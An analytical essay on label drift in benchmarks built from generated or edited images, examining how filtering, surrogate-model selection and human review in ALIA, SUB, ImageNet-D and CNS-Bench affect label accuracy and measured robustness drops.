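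The filters seem to help, most clearly for the birds, where the difference is larger than the spread. But the comparison does not separate the effect of removing edits that damaged the class from the effect of removing edits that changed nothing, and it gives no estimate of how many birds changed species. The editing program also mattered: when Dunlap and colleagues edited the camera-trap photographs with InstructPix2Pix, accuracy was only 76.23%, and they note that the program often erased most of the original information.

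An earlier version of the study also covered aircraft. On the project's code page, Dunlap and colleagues report that they found a bug, reran their experiments, and replaced the aircraft dataset with Waterbirds because the aircraft dataset had various issues. In the new runs, ALIA's edits were less useful than images generated from text alone for aircraft, and less useful than traditional augmentation for birds. The aircraft results are therefore poor evidence that the filter protects fine-grained classes.

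The rule would be a bad choice for a test set even if it worked as intended. It would discard the pictures that the classifier classifies with high confidence, whether correctly or not, and keep those it classifies with low confidence. The pictures kept would include many that are valid but difficult, along with many of birds that have lost half their markings.

### Who can check a species

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) was more cautious about which birds to generate. It used FLUX, a newer generator, to make 20 pictures of each of the 200 CUB species, and kept only the 33 species for which a classifier got all 20 right. FLUX did not necessarily fail on the other 167, because the classifier is 88% accurate on real photographs. At that rate, it would get all 20 right for only about 8% of species even if every picture were correct.

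They then changed one feature of each bird, for example giving a blue jay a yellow crown. From 500 pictures of each pairing of bird and feature, a visual question-answering model selected the 50 that showed the new feature most clearly. People checked a sample for, among other things, whether the bird differed too much from the original species. After these checks, 38,400 of roughly 742,500 pictures remained.

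Asking people to compare an image with the original species makes the task easier for those who could not name the species. But they still need to know which markings define it to judge whether a difference makes the bird a different species. Bader and colleagues also changed the birds rather than their surroundings, so their study cannot show how often an image still depicts the same species after its background changes.

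*TaxaAdapter* (2026), which presents a generator for images of species, gives a reason to expect label drift when a prompt puts a fine-grained class in a new context. Prompts that place a species in a rare or unseen setting, such as a Brewer's sparrow on the roof of a car, often fail to produce accurate images. For species with few photographs, the generator sometimes blurs fine markings or lets background texture dominate. In the study, large vision-language models judge the visible traits and may give some too much or too little weight. The paper leaves a fuller evaluation by people and against expert data to future work.

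An expert who checks edited pictures should name the species without seeing the label, and should be allowed to say that the picture does not show enough to decide. A confident answer that differs from the label suggests label drift. If the expert cannot decide, the label may still be right, but the picture has a baseline risk of error that the benchmark should not count against the classifier.

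## Selecting the images that models get wrong (ImageNet-D)

Household objects are much easier to check than sparrows, since most people can tell whether a picture shows a backpack. ImageNet-D consists of generated pictures of such objects, but Zhang and colleagues kept only those that four models had all misclassified. A picture that doesn't show its labelled object is far more likely to be kept than one that does, so the selection concentrates any label drift the generator produces.

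### From 61,811 combinations to 4,835 pictures

The benchmark covers 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, including benches, ladles and plungers. Zhang and colleagues took 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from Broden, an existing dataset, and paired every class with each. Each prompt describes an object with one unusual feature, such as "A knitted backpack" or "A backpack made of leather". They used Stable Diffusion to generate images for all 113 × 547 = 61,811 combinations.

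The resulting pool was easy. The table shows how often CLIP (in its ViT-L/14 version) gave the right class.

| Pictures | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.64% |
| ObjectNet photographs | 66.91% |
| Generated, new backgrounds | 95.79% |
| Generated, new textures | 94.02% |
| Generated, new materials | 93.75% |

CLIP did better on objects in unusual settings than on real photographs, perhaps partly because of the shared text encoder. If CLIP never gave a drifted picture its intended label, its accuracy implies that at most about 4% of the background pictures in the pool and 6% of the others had drifted.

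To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues used four surrogate models: three versions of CLIP, including the one in the table, and a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training. They kept a picture only if all four models misclassified it. After human review, 4,835 pictures remained, of which 3,764 have new backgrounds, 498 have new textures and 573 have new materials.

The ImageNet-D paper does not state the size of the pool, but a separate training experiment in it used 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. If those images came from the same pool, at most about 4% of the pool ended up in the benchmark.

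### Why the selection collects wrong labels

In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 pictures, 1% are out-of-class. All the surrogates' predictions differ from the label for 90% of the out-of-class pictures, but for only 1% of the valid ones. The selection then keeps 900 of the 1,000 out-of-class pictures and 990 of the 99,000 valid ones, so about 48% of the selected pictures have a wrong label, compared with 1% of the pool.

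Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a study of benchmarks that select images in this way, gives the general relation:

wrong share after selection = wrong share in the pool × (share of wrongly labelled images kept / share of all images kept)

With the invented numbers this is 1% × 90% / 1.89%, or 47.6%. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Out-of-class share of the pool | Out-of-class pictures that fool all surrogates | Valid pictures that fool all surrogates | Wrong labels after selection |
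|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 29% |
| 1% | 90% | 3% | 23% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 3% | 90% | 1% | 74% |

Better surrogates increase the share of selected pictures that don't show the labelled object. They misclassify fewer valid pictures, so fewer of those are selected, but they are no more likely to predict "ladle" for a picture without a ladle. Adding surrogates has a similar effect, because each additional model correctly classifies some of the valid pictures that the others misclassified.

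### The same rule applied to photographs

Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, using new labels from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators to draw a box around every object that stands out at first sight and belongs to an ImageNet class, and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Guo left out undecided photographs and found 11.1% incorrect.

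When Guo applied ImageNet-D's four-model rule to these photographs, 10.8% of them passed, and 41.4% of those had a wrong label. So about 40% of the wrongly labelled photographs passed, compared with about 7% of the correctly labelled ones.

These rates do not apply to the generated pool. CLIP alone misclassified only 4% to 6% of that pool, so fewer valid pictures in it can have fooled all four models. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten broad classes, may be a closer match because the best classifier Guo used makes hardly any mistakes on it. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels disagree with the most common human answer, but about half of the pictures that passed Guo's strictest selections were mislabelled. The counts are small (seven of 13 in one case), but they show that selecting the pictures models get wrong can greatly increase the share of wrong labels, even when the pool has very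 few.

Guo points out that applying the rule to photographs cannot measure how accurate the labels in the released benchmark are, because the benchmark contains different pictures and went through human review. But it gives an idea of how many pictures the reviewers might have had to remove.

Selection also increases the share of wrong labels that reviewers' mistakes leave in the benchmark. Suppose reviewers accept every valid picture and mistakenly accept 5% of the out-of-class ones. In the invented example, they would let 45 of the 900 through, so about 4% of the finished benchmark would have a wrong label. If they reviewed the whole pool with the same error rate, only 0.05% of the accepted pictures would have one.

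Review had very different results for two benchmarks made from photographs that models misclassify. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the automatic selection. One annotator who checked a sample for Guo found 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ordinary ImageNet. The review of ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels, yet 32% of the pictures that Guo could trace back to ImageNet still had no correct label.

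### The review by students and workers

Graduate students first reviewed the pictures selected for ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues then had Mechanical Turk workers evaluate the labels. Each worker practised on two pictures with known answers and then judged up to 20 more. For every picture, workers answered two yes-or-no questions: whether they could recognise the named object in it, and whether the object shown could be used as the named object.

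Zhang and colleagues included four checks in each task. One picture showed the named class so clearly that several models had classified it correctly, and the worker had to say yes. Another showed something else, such as a ladle when the named object was a chair, and the worker had to say no. Two other pictures each appeared twice, and the worker had to give the same answer both times. The researchers discarded the answers if the worker failed any check. They collected answers from ten workers per picture, and 679 qualified workers completed 1,540 tasks. In the supplement, they report 91.09% agreement on pictures sampled from ImageNet-D.

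The checks work well against carelessness. A worker answering at random would pass all four in one task out of 16 if only one of the questions counted, and in one out of 256 if both did. But the negative check would not catch a worker who accepts every bench or stool as a chair, because a ladle is nothing like a chair. The consistency check may also raise agreement slightly by removing workers who changed their minds about a doubtful picture.

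The workers probably saw only part of the benchmark. With ten workers per picture, 1,540 tasks of at most 20 pictures cover at most 3,080 different pictures, and fewer once the planted checks are excluded. The number could be higher if many pictures had fewer than ten valid answers left. Still, the workers' answers seem to have been used to measure quality on a sample, which would mean that the students removed most or all of the discarded pictures. Zhang and colleagues do not describe the students' instructions.

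They also do not define the 91.09%. If it is the share of "yes" answers, it could mean that about one worker in eleven did not answer "yes" for each picture, or that about 9% of the pictures had drifted and everyone rejected them. If it measures how often workers agreed with one another, it also includes agreement that a picture is wrong. Without ratings of real photographs by the same workers, which the ImageNet* study had, it is unclear what figure a perfect benchmark would get.

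Zhang and colleagues don't report, in the article or its supplement, how many candidates were rejected or how many workers had to accept a picture. They released folders of backgrounds, textures, materials and questions, but no rejected pictures or votes. The rejection rate would be especially useful for this benchmark. If the students removed half of the candidates, the selection probably gathered wrong labels on the scale that Guo's results suggest. A rate of 5% would mean either that the generator rarely failed to draw the intended class or that the students were lenient.

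### Objects that count because of their use

Zhang and colleagues accept an image if workers can recognise the main object or if the object can be used as the labelled class. They chose this rule because many of the combinations are rare in the real world. The rule makes some sense because people define many household objects by their use, so a knitted backpack that can carry things is still a backpack.

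The rule affects texture and material edits most, because these change the object itself. A ladle made of fabric would be useless for soup, but it qualifies if people can recognise its shape. An object that nobody would call a ladle also qualifies if it could scoop soup. Requiring a "yes" to both questions would exclude both pictures.

Accepting an object for its use is risky when several classes have similar uses. In one published example, the label is "ladle", the material is "painted", and CLIP's answer is "mixing bowl". A small bowl with a handle could serve as a ladle, so a worker could reasonably answer "yes" to the second question even if "bowl" were the better name. A classifier that answered "mixing bowl" would still be marked wrong. By the definition of label drift, such a picture has drifted if people no longer see a ladle in it, even if they could use the object as one.

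Neither question has the workers check whether another class fits better. This matters more after selection, because four models have already predicted some other class for every picture the workers see. The questions also don't cover other objects in the picture, although Zhang and colleagues wanted pictures of a single class. In another example, CLIP labels a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket". That label is wrong if it was based on the court, but reasonable if the generator also drew a racket.

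The final counts are weak evidence that the standard was more lenient for materials. The final set has about 16 pictures per 100 class-material combinations and about seven per 100 class-background combinations. CLIP's error rate in the pool was only 1.5 times as high for materials as for backgrounds, but the other surrogates may have had more trouble with materials, or the number of pictures per combination may have differed. Publishing the answers to the two questions separately would show how many pictures qualified by use alone.

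### What the low scores measure

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet, had the largest drop, at 60 points. The last column of this table gives scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs that the surrogates had misclassified. Zhang and colleagues report these scores for only a few models.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Photographs the surrogates got wrong |
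|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 12.64% | |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14% | 12.00% | |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 67.95% | 21.90% | 11.09% |

None of these models was a surrogate, so the scores support the claim that the images are also hard for models that weren't used to select them. In a separate test on three unseen models, accuracy fell as the number of surrogates rose from one to eight, though it fell more slowly after four. Some of this decline could come from a growing share of wrong labels, if the researchers ran the test before the human review.

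Guo's results suggest that wrong labels are only part of the explanation. Guo selected photographs that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. These models averaged 22% accuracy, and about half of their errors were on photographs with wrong labels. On the 444 photographs whose labels two independent relabellings had confirmed, they averaged 44%, still far below their 79% on all validation photographs.

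The "unseen" models are partly related to the surrogates. CLIP (ViT-B/16) is a smaller model from the same family as two of them, and ResNet-101 was trained on the same photographs as the ResNet-50. Three of the surrogates are CLIP models, so the selection should lower the scores of CLIP models most, yet they score about 22% while the ImageNet-trained models score between 7% and 15%. The selection therefore probably doesn't explain the CLIP models' advantage on these pictures, though the shared text encoder may have helped them.

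ImageNet-D scores are almost no guide to accuracy on ordinary generated pictures. Suppose the benchmark is 4% of the pool. If ResNet-101 scored 90% on the remaining 96%, its accuracy on the whole pool would be about 87%, and if it scored 70%, about 68%. Its 12.64% on ImageNet-D is consistent with both. CLIP (ViT-L/14), the only model with a published score on the pool, was more accurate on generated pictures than on photographs.

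The drops also don't measure how much a new background or material lowers accuracy. The last column of the table is for unedited photographs, and selection alone lowered CLIP's accuracy on them by 57 points, more than the 46 points on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that synthetic images are about as good as natural ones for finding shared failures, which seems right. But it also means that selecting failures can produce a drop this large without any deliberate change of background or material.

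Wrong labels may explain why the photographs look harder than ImageNet-D. If 41.4% of the photographs were mislabelled, as in Guo's test of the rule, and CLIP never matched a wrong label, CLIP's accuracy on the correctly labelled photographs would be about 19%, close to its 21.9% on the reviewed benchmark.

A fairer way to measure a background's effect would be to compare the share of its pictures that all four surrogates get wrong, after review, with the same share for plain prompts such as "A backpack". Zhang and colleagues had most of what this comparison requires, but they report no set of plain-prompt pictures like the one made for ImageNet*.

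Their training experiment suggests that the look of generated pictures plays a part. Adding the 111,098 easy generated pictures to a ResNet-18's training raised its score on ImageNet-D from 8.6% to 27.9%, while adding the same number of photographs raised it to only 10.4%. The generated pictures improved accuracy on ObjectNet's real photographs by only 4.6 points. Most of the gain on ImageNet-D was therefore specific to generated pictures of this kind, rather than a general improvement in recognising objects in unusual settings.

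### A choice between two answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. Their answers may not match any class name, so the researchers asked "What is the main object in this image?" and gave two options: the labelled class and the wrong class to which CLIP (ViT-L/14) had given the highest probability.

A model that guesses gets half of such questions right, while a classifier choosing among over a hundred classes would get almost none right by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k) / 2, so k equals twice the accuracy minus 1. This correction doubles the drops:

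| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop | Drop after correcting for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 71.96% | 16.8 points | 33.6 points |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 49.65% | 29.7 points | 59.3 points |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08% | 71.95% | 17.1 points | 34.3 points |

LLaVA's 49.65% is about what a coin toss would achieve, so these models' smaller drops don't show that they are more robust than the classifiers. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) identifies weak wrong options as a cause of inflated scores in multiple-choice tests of this kind.

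On ImageNet-D, though, the wrong option is unusually hard to rule out. CLIP was a surrogate and misclassified every image, so the wrong option is always CLIP's first choice. On ordinary photographs, CLIP's first choice is usually right, and the wrong option is then its second choice. Part of the drop between the two columns can therefore come from the choice of wrong option rather than from the images.

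The correction assumes that a model that can't identify the object picks each option equally often. But LLaVA chose the labelled class for only 40.5% of the texture pictures and 36.3% of the material pictures, so it systematically chose CLIP's wrong answer more often than chance. LLaVA may make the same mistakes as CLIP because it processes pictures with a CLIP encoder. Alternatively, CLIP's answer may often describe the picture better, perhaps where an object counted as the labelled class only because of its use. MiniGPT-4 chose the labelled class for about 72% of both kinds of picture, which makes the first explanation more likely for most of them.

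Label drift would distort these scores more than the classifiers'. Suppose that the 8.9% missing from the workers' agreement were all drifted pictures and that every model failed on them. ResNet-101's accuracy on the valid pictures would then be 13.9% instead of 12.6%, a small change compared with its 55-point drop. MiniGPT-4's would be 79.0% instead of 72.0%, so drift would account for about 7 points of its 17-point drop. A model also cannot answer that the picture shows neither of the two options, and if the picture really shows CLIP's answer, a model that identifies it correctly will always be marked wrong.

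Giving the classifiers the same two options would make the scores comparable. This only requires checking which of the two classes each classifier assigns the higher probability. CLIP (ViT-L/14) would score zero by construction.

### Later scores and audits

No one appears to have published a relabelling of ImageNet-D. Guo's audits of released benchmarks cover ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard, and Volkov and colleagues trace label problems into six test sets derived from ImageNet, but ImageNet-D is not one of them. There also seem to be no ImageNet-D scores for models from 2025 and 2026.

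The most recent result comes from a software company's tutorial, so it deserves some caution. In *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, Sahota reports scores of 41.92% for AIMv2, a model trained to predict parts of images and their captions, and 25.07% for CLIP (ViT-B/32). Zhang and colleagues had measured 21.61% for the same version of CLIP, so differences in setup can change a score by over 3 points. AIMv2's lead is much larger than that, though some of it may come from how the images were selected, which involved three CLIP models but not AIMv2. Other figures for "ImageNet-D" need checking, because *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) uses the name for an unrelated set made from the DomainNet collection.

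If 10% of the labels were wrong, an audit of 400 randomly chosen pictures would be enough to estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points. Raters should see the labelled class and the class the surrogate models predicted side by side, in random order, and be able to answer "both" or "neither". Their answers would separate the pictures that models misclassified from those the models got right.

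## Label loss as an edit grows stronger (CNS-Bench)

ImageNet-D treats a shift as either present or absent, but snow and fog vary in degree. A fox is easy to recognise in light snow but may look like a white mound when buried in a snowdrift. Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench to strengthen a shift step by step in the same picture. They also labelled pictures at every step, so their counts show how label drift grows as an edit gets stronger.

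The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes, from "hammerhead" to "volcano", and 14 shifts. Eight are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo), and six are weather or air-quality conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm).

### How an adapter sets the strength

A user can prompt an image generator for heavy snow but can't reliably prompt for a third of that amount, and changing the prompt often changes the rest of the picture too. Dünkel and colleagues first tried adding a growing share of the difference between two captions' CLIP vectors. This worked for some classes, but for others the layout changed or the pictures became unrealistic.

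They then turned to a technique that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Sliders*, developed for artists who want fine control over attributes such as eye size or lighting. It adds an adapter, a small set of trained numbers, to the generator's weights:

adapted weights = original weights + s × adapter

The program trains the adapter while the original weights stay fixed. Given the class alone as a prompt, the adapted generator should favour pictures that would also suit the prompt "[class] in heavy snow":

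adapted probability ∝ P(picture | class) × P(picture | class in the shift)^η

The exponent η is constant during training. After training, s sets the severity of the shift, from 0 for the unshifted picture to 2.5 for the strongest shift in the benchmark. Each combination of class and shift has its own adapter, and the 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours to train. To specify the class, the prompts use words learned by textual inversion, as in ImageNet*.

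The early denoising steps largely determine a picture's layout, so an adapter that is active from the start can rearrange the whole scene. CNS-Bench therefore activates it only for the last 75 of 100 steps. By then the object has its rough position and outline, and the adapter mostly changes its appearance and surroundings. This should reduce label drift, but the adapter can still alter details that the later steps determine, such as the markings on a ladybug.

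Severity is a generator setting and doesn't directly measure how much snow appears in an image. When Dünkel and colleagues raised severity by 0.5, CLIP similarity to the requested shift rose in 73% of cases. People who inspected the images could clearly identify the shift in 24% of them at severity 1.0, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2.0 and 84% at 2.5. A classifier that loses almost no accuracy at severity 1.0 has therefore passed a very mild test.

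### The drift curve

Dünkel and colleagues used two shifts, snow and cartoon style, for the labelled set. For each class and shift, they generated pictures from 20 seeds at six severities, which gave 4,000 pictures per severity. A seed is a number that fixes the starting noise, so the six pictures from one seed show roughly the same scene as the shift gets stronger.

Some seeds gave a poor picture before any shift. The researchers removed a seed if its unshifted picture had low CLIP similarity to the class or if a classifier got its class wrong. This left 2,966 pictures per severity. Any further loss of the class among them should come from the adapter.

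The table gives the number of pictures still in class at each severity. The fourth column shows the false drop in accuracy that the lost labels would cause for a classifier with 90% accuracy on pictures still in class and 10% on the others. The last column shows how much accuracy ResNet-50 actually lost on the released benchmark, averaged over all 14 shifts.

| Severity | In class | Not clearly in class | False drop without a filter | ResNet-50's drop after filtering |
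|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,966 | 0% | 0 points | |
| 0.5 | 2,955 | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| 1.0 | 2,906 | 2.0% | 1.6 points | 2 points |
| 1.5 | 2,740 | 7.6% | 6.1 points | 6 points |
| 2.0 | 2,498 | 15.8% | 12.6 points | 11 points |
| 2.5 | 2,110 | 28.9% | 23.1 points | 18 points |

The loss accelerates as severity rises. Between severity 0 and 1.0, 2% of the pictures stop clearly belonging to their class, and another 13% do so in the last step alone, from 2.0 to 2.5. The false drop is about as large as ResNet-50's measured drop from severity 1.0 onwards, although the two columns cover different sets of shifts. A classifier that handles mild shifts but fails on strong ones would produce a similarly shaped drop, so the accuracy curve of an unfiltered benchmark would not show that part of the drop was false.

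The published counts combine the snow and cartoon shifts. Label loss may well be higher for cartoons, since a style changes the object itself. The surviving seeds are also probably easier than average, because both CLIP and a classifier recognised their unshifted pictures, so label loss might rise faster with edit strength for an ordinary seed.

### What the annotators saw

Most pictures in the "in class" column never reached a person. A program accepted a picture as easy if it passed three tests:

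- A classifier built on DINOv2 gave the right class.
- At least one of three ImageNet-trained classifiers (ResNet-50, DeiT-B and ViT-B) did so too.
- The picture's CLIP similarity to the class was high enough, by a threshold that about 90% of ImageNet's validation photographs pass.

About 2,700 hard pictures remained. Fourteen graduate students labelled them as "class", "partly class" or "not class", with two students labelling each picture. A picture counted as out-of-class if either student chose "not class", as partly in class if both chose "partly class", and as in class otherwise.

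Subtracting the easy pictures from the totals shows how many of the hard ones the annotators accepted.

| Severity | Hard pictures | Accepted as in class | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| 1.0 | 153 | 93 | 61% |
| 1.5 | 487 | 261 | 54% |
| 2.0 | 823 | 355 | 43% |
| 2.5 | 1,237 | 381 | 31% |

Overall they accepted 1,116 of 2,737 hard pictures, or 41%. If Dünkel and colleagues had used the three automatic tests to filter the pictures, they would have discarded all 1,116. These pictures are the most useful for a robustness benchmark, because people still recognise the object and at least some models do not.

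The two-rater rule is strict about rejection, since a single "not class" answer is enough to reject a picture. If each annotator independently gave that answer by mistake for 5% of valid pictures, the pair would reject almost 10% of them. The rule is more lenient about doubtful pictures, since one "class" outweighs one "partly class". The annotators also sometimes saw several severities of the same scene in a row, and someone who has just seen a fox in light snow will find it more easily in heavy snow.

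For each class, the annotators first had to label a real ImageNet photograph. In principle this is a control like the one in the ImageNet* study, but the instructions introduced the photograph as a realistic example of the class, so the answers would be a poor measure of how often annotators reject valid pictures. Dünkel and colleagues do not report these answers.

The check is weaker for easy pictures, which count as valid without human review if they pass all three automatic tests. For example, a cartoon of a baseball field without a player might pass as "ballplayer", one of the classes. ResNet-50 and the other two classifiers are also among the models that the benchmark tests. When one of them predicts the original label for a drifted picture, that prediction helps the picture count as valid and is then scored as correct. Such cases should be rare because the DINOv2 classifier must also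 predict the label, but the true drift curve may lie somewhat above the published one.

### Four filters with two votes

The annotators labelled a few thousand pictures, and Dünkel and colleagues had generated 420,000 for the benchmark. They needed an automatic filter for the rest and used the labelled set to design it. The filter computes four similarities for each picture:

- CLIP similarity to the text "A picture of a [class]"
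- CLIP similarity to the text "A picture of a [class] in [shift]"
- CLIP similarity to the unshifted picture from the same seed
- DINOv2 similarity to that unshifted picture

Each of the four similarities has its own threshold, and the program removes a picture if two fall below theirs. The second text is included because a picture of a fox in a snowstorm matches "a picture of a fox" rather poorly, even if the fox is easy to see. The last two comparisons do not use the class name, so they still work when CLIP has learned that name badly.

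Dünkel and colleagues compared this filter with CLIP text similarity by itself, the method that earlier benchmarks had used.

| Filter | Out-of-class pictures removed | Valid pictures removed | All pictures judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Four-part filter | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The two filters remove nearly the same share of out-of-class pictures, but CLIP text similarity removes three times as many valid ones.

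The figures for CLIP also contain a clue about how many pictures lost their class outright. If p is the share of out-of-class pictures in the set, then

0.65 = p × 0.90 + (1 − p) × 0.64

and p is about 4%. Rounding in the published figures allows anything up to about 8%. Over all six severities, 9.1% of the labelled pictures were not clearly in class. If the rates refer to the whole labelled set, a good part of that 9.1% would be "partly class", like the ladybug without dots, and fewer than 28.9% of the pictures at severity 2.5 would have drifted in the strict sense.

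The combined filter removes 88% of the out-of-class pictures. This is lower than one might expect, because Dünkel and colleagues set each of the four thresholds so that its filter alone would remove more than 90%. A picture gets past the combined filter only if at least three of the four filters miss it. For 12% to get through, the individual filters' mistakes must fall almost entirely on the same pictures. Adding another similarity measure of the same kind would therefore probably catch few of the remaining pictures.

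Dünkel and colleagues do not mention a separate set of labelled pictures for testing the thresholds. With only four thresholds and thousands of pictures, this matters little for snow and cartoons, but it matters more for the 12 shifts that have no such labels. Turning a golden retriever into a sculpture changes a picture differently from covering the dog in snow, so a threshold that suits snow could be too strict for sculptures or too lenient for smog.

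The four-part filter also probably looks slightly better in this comparison than it is, because it uses DINOv2, and a DINOv2 classifier helped select the easy pictures, which count as valid. CLIP text similarity has a similar advantage, because the easy pictures also had to pass a CLIP text test.

### What the filters do to 1,000 pictures

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures at one severity, 900 are valid and 100 are out-of-class. A classifier has 90% accuracy on unshifted pictures and 80% on the 900 valid ones, so the shift itself lowers its accuracy by 10 points. It gets 720 of the valid pictures right and 180 wrong, and its prediction never matches the label of an out-of-class picture.

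The CLIP text filter removes 90 out-of-class pictures and 324 valid ones. If those 324 were a random sample of the valid pictures, the classifier's accuracy on the remaining valid pictures would still be 80%. But heavy snow both lowers a picture's similarity to "a picture of a fox" and makes the fox harder to classify, so the filter will tend to remove the difficult pictures. In this example, both filters remove a valid picture twice as often if the classifier gets it wrong. The CLIP filter then removes 60% of the 180 valid pictures the classifier gets wrong and 30% of the 720 it gets right, while the four-part filter removes 20% and 10%.

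| Pictures kept | Valid, classified correctly | Valid, misclassified | Out-of-class | Measured accuracy | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All valid ones and no others | 720 | 180 | 0 | 80.0% | 10.0 points |
| Everything | 720 | 180 | 100 | 72.0% | 18.0 points |
| After the CLIP text filter | 504 | 72 | 10 | 86.0% | 4.0 points |
| After the four-part filter | 648 | 144 | 12 | 80.6% | 9.4 points |

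Both filters leave a similar share of out-of-class pictures, 1.7% for CLIP and 1.5% for the four-part filter, but the CLIP filter keeps only 72 difficult valid pictures, compared with 144 for the four-part filter. With the CLIP filter, the classifier appears to lose only 4 points, less than half of the true drop, so it looks more robust than it is. Using no filter gives a slightly larger error in the opposite direction.

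ResNet-50's results on the labelled set follow the same pattern. Its accuracy fell about as much on the pictures that the four-part filter kept as on those labelled valid, but it fell less on the pictures that CLIP text similarity kept.

Part of this agreement can come from two errors that cancel. In the example, the four-part filter removes too many difficult pictures, which raises accuracy on valid pictures from 80% to 81.8%. The 12 remaining out-of-class pictures then lower overall accuracy to 80.6%. With different shares of drifted and difficult pictures, the errors would not cancel as closely.

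It is therefore hard to judge a benchmark's quality from its rejection rate without knowing what share of the rejected pictures were valid. ImageNet* relied on CLIP text similarity and rejected up to 70% of the pictures for a shift. Its class threshold came from real photographs, so the 36% figure does not apply to it, but its measured drops may be too small for the same reason.

### Keeping a seed only if every severity passes

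For each class and shift, CNS-Bench keeps a seed only if its pictures at all six severities are valid. This rule removes 54% of the 420,000 generated pictures and leaves 192,168, or 32,028 at each severity.

This rule makes accuracies comparable across severities. For a given shift, accuracy at every severity is measured on the same classes and starting scenes, whereas LANCE's originals and edits had different mixes of classes. The rule is also needed to find what Dünkel and colleagues call a failure point, the lowest severity at which a classifier gets a picture wrong. If the fox disappeared at severity 2.0, a classifier that had been right up to then would seem to fail there.

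The failure points differ between shifts. Under snow, more pictures fail at each step, while under the cartoon style many fail at a strength of about 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may switch to "comic book" at that point, which is an ImageNet class. A cartoon of a fox still shows a fox, so its label has not drifted. But "comic book" also reasonably describes the picture, and the benchmark counts that answer as an error.

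The rule can also discard valid pictures, because one rejected picture removes the five others from its seed. If the filter wrongly flagged 12% of valid pictures at each of the five shifted severities, independently of one another, the rule would remove 47% of the seeds whose pictures were all valid. The real loss should be smaller, because a seed flagged at severity 2.0 will often be flagged at 2.5 as well. In the labelled set, 53% of the original seeds were still in class at severity 2.5, compared with the 46% that the benchmark kept over all its shifts.

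The seeds that survive filtering probably produce pictures of large, typical objects that remain recognisable under the strongest shift. ResNet-50 scores 91% on the benchmark's unshifted pictures, but only 74% on unfiltered pictures from the same kind of prompt for 100 randomly chosen classes. Some of that gap comes from the choice of classes. For snow and cartoons, Dünkel and colleagues found that accuracy started higher on their 100 classes than on all 1,000, but dropped by similar amounts.

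### Three drifted pictures in 300

Dünkel and colleagues drew 300 pictures at random from the filtered benchmark and had two people check each one. Three were out-of-class (1%, 95% Wilson interval about 0.3% to 2.9%). The random sample was not limited to snow and cartoons, and it also included easy pictures of the kind that had skipped human review in the labelled set.

The result fits the filter's measured rates. With r for the share of drifted pictures before filtering,

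share after filtering = r × 0.12 / (r × 0.12 + (1 − r) × 0.88)

This gives 0.6% if r is the 4% estimated from the CLIP figures, and 1.3% if it is the full 9.1%.

Drift at the strongest severity can be higher than the 1% average, and a random sample of 300 contains only about 50 pictures per severity. If the remaining drift is spread across severities as it is in the labelled set, about half of it is at the strongest severity, 2.5, where 3.2% of the pictures would have lost their class. That would explain about 2.5 points of ResNet-50's 18-point drop at that severity, so most of the drop would be real.

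With about 21 pictures per shift, the sample is too small to judge each shift separately. If all three drifted pictures came from the same shift, 14% of that shift's sample would be wrong. Checking 300 pictures per shift at severity 2.5 would require 4,200 in total, not many more than the 2,700 the students had already labelled.

Some of the accuracy differences in the benchmark are much larger than the remaining label drift. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 91% to 72% at severity 2.5, while that of CLIP (ViT-L/14) falls from 87% to 82%. ResNet-50 is ahead up to severity 1.0 and behind from 1.5 onwards. A drift of 3% could not reverse a ten-point gap on the same pictures, though using CLIP in the filter may have favoured it. Differences of one or two points between models at high severity are less reliable.

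### Remaining confounders and real weather

Even when an image's label is correct, something other than the snow may have caused the classifier's error. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not eliminate all confounders, because the data used to train CLIP is biased, and that a failure cannot always be attributed to the intended shift alone. Some confounding is deliberate, since they trained a separate adapter for each class partly to capture what accompanies a shift for that class in the real world. If pictures of jeeps in snow usually show mountain roads, the adapter for jeeps may add a mountain road along with the snow.

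The unshifted pictures serve as a null edit, like the base set of ImageNet*, but they do not account for artifacts that the adapter introduces as its weight grows. One could measure those artifacts by training an adapter on a caption that describes no visible change, such as "a fox in a picture", and running it at severity 2.5.

Dünkel and colleagues also compared their generated weather images with real photographs. They used *OOD-CV*, a dataset by Zhao, Yu and colleagues that shows ten object categories under unusual conditions, including bad weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the dataset's training set, then tested it on 500 of the weather photographs and on generated pictures of the same categories.

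| Real photographs | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7% |

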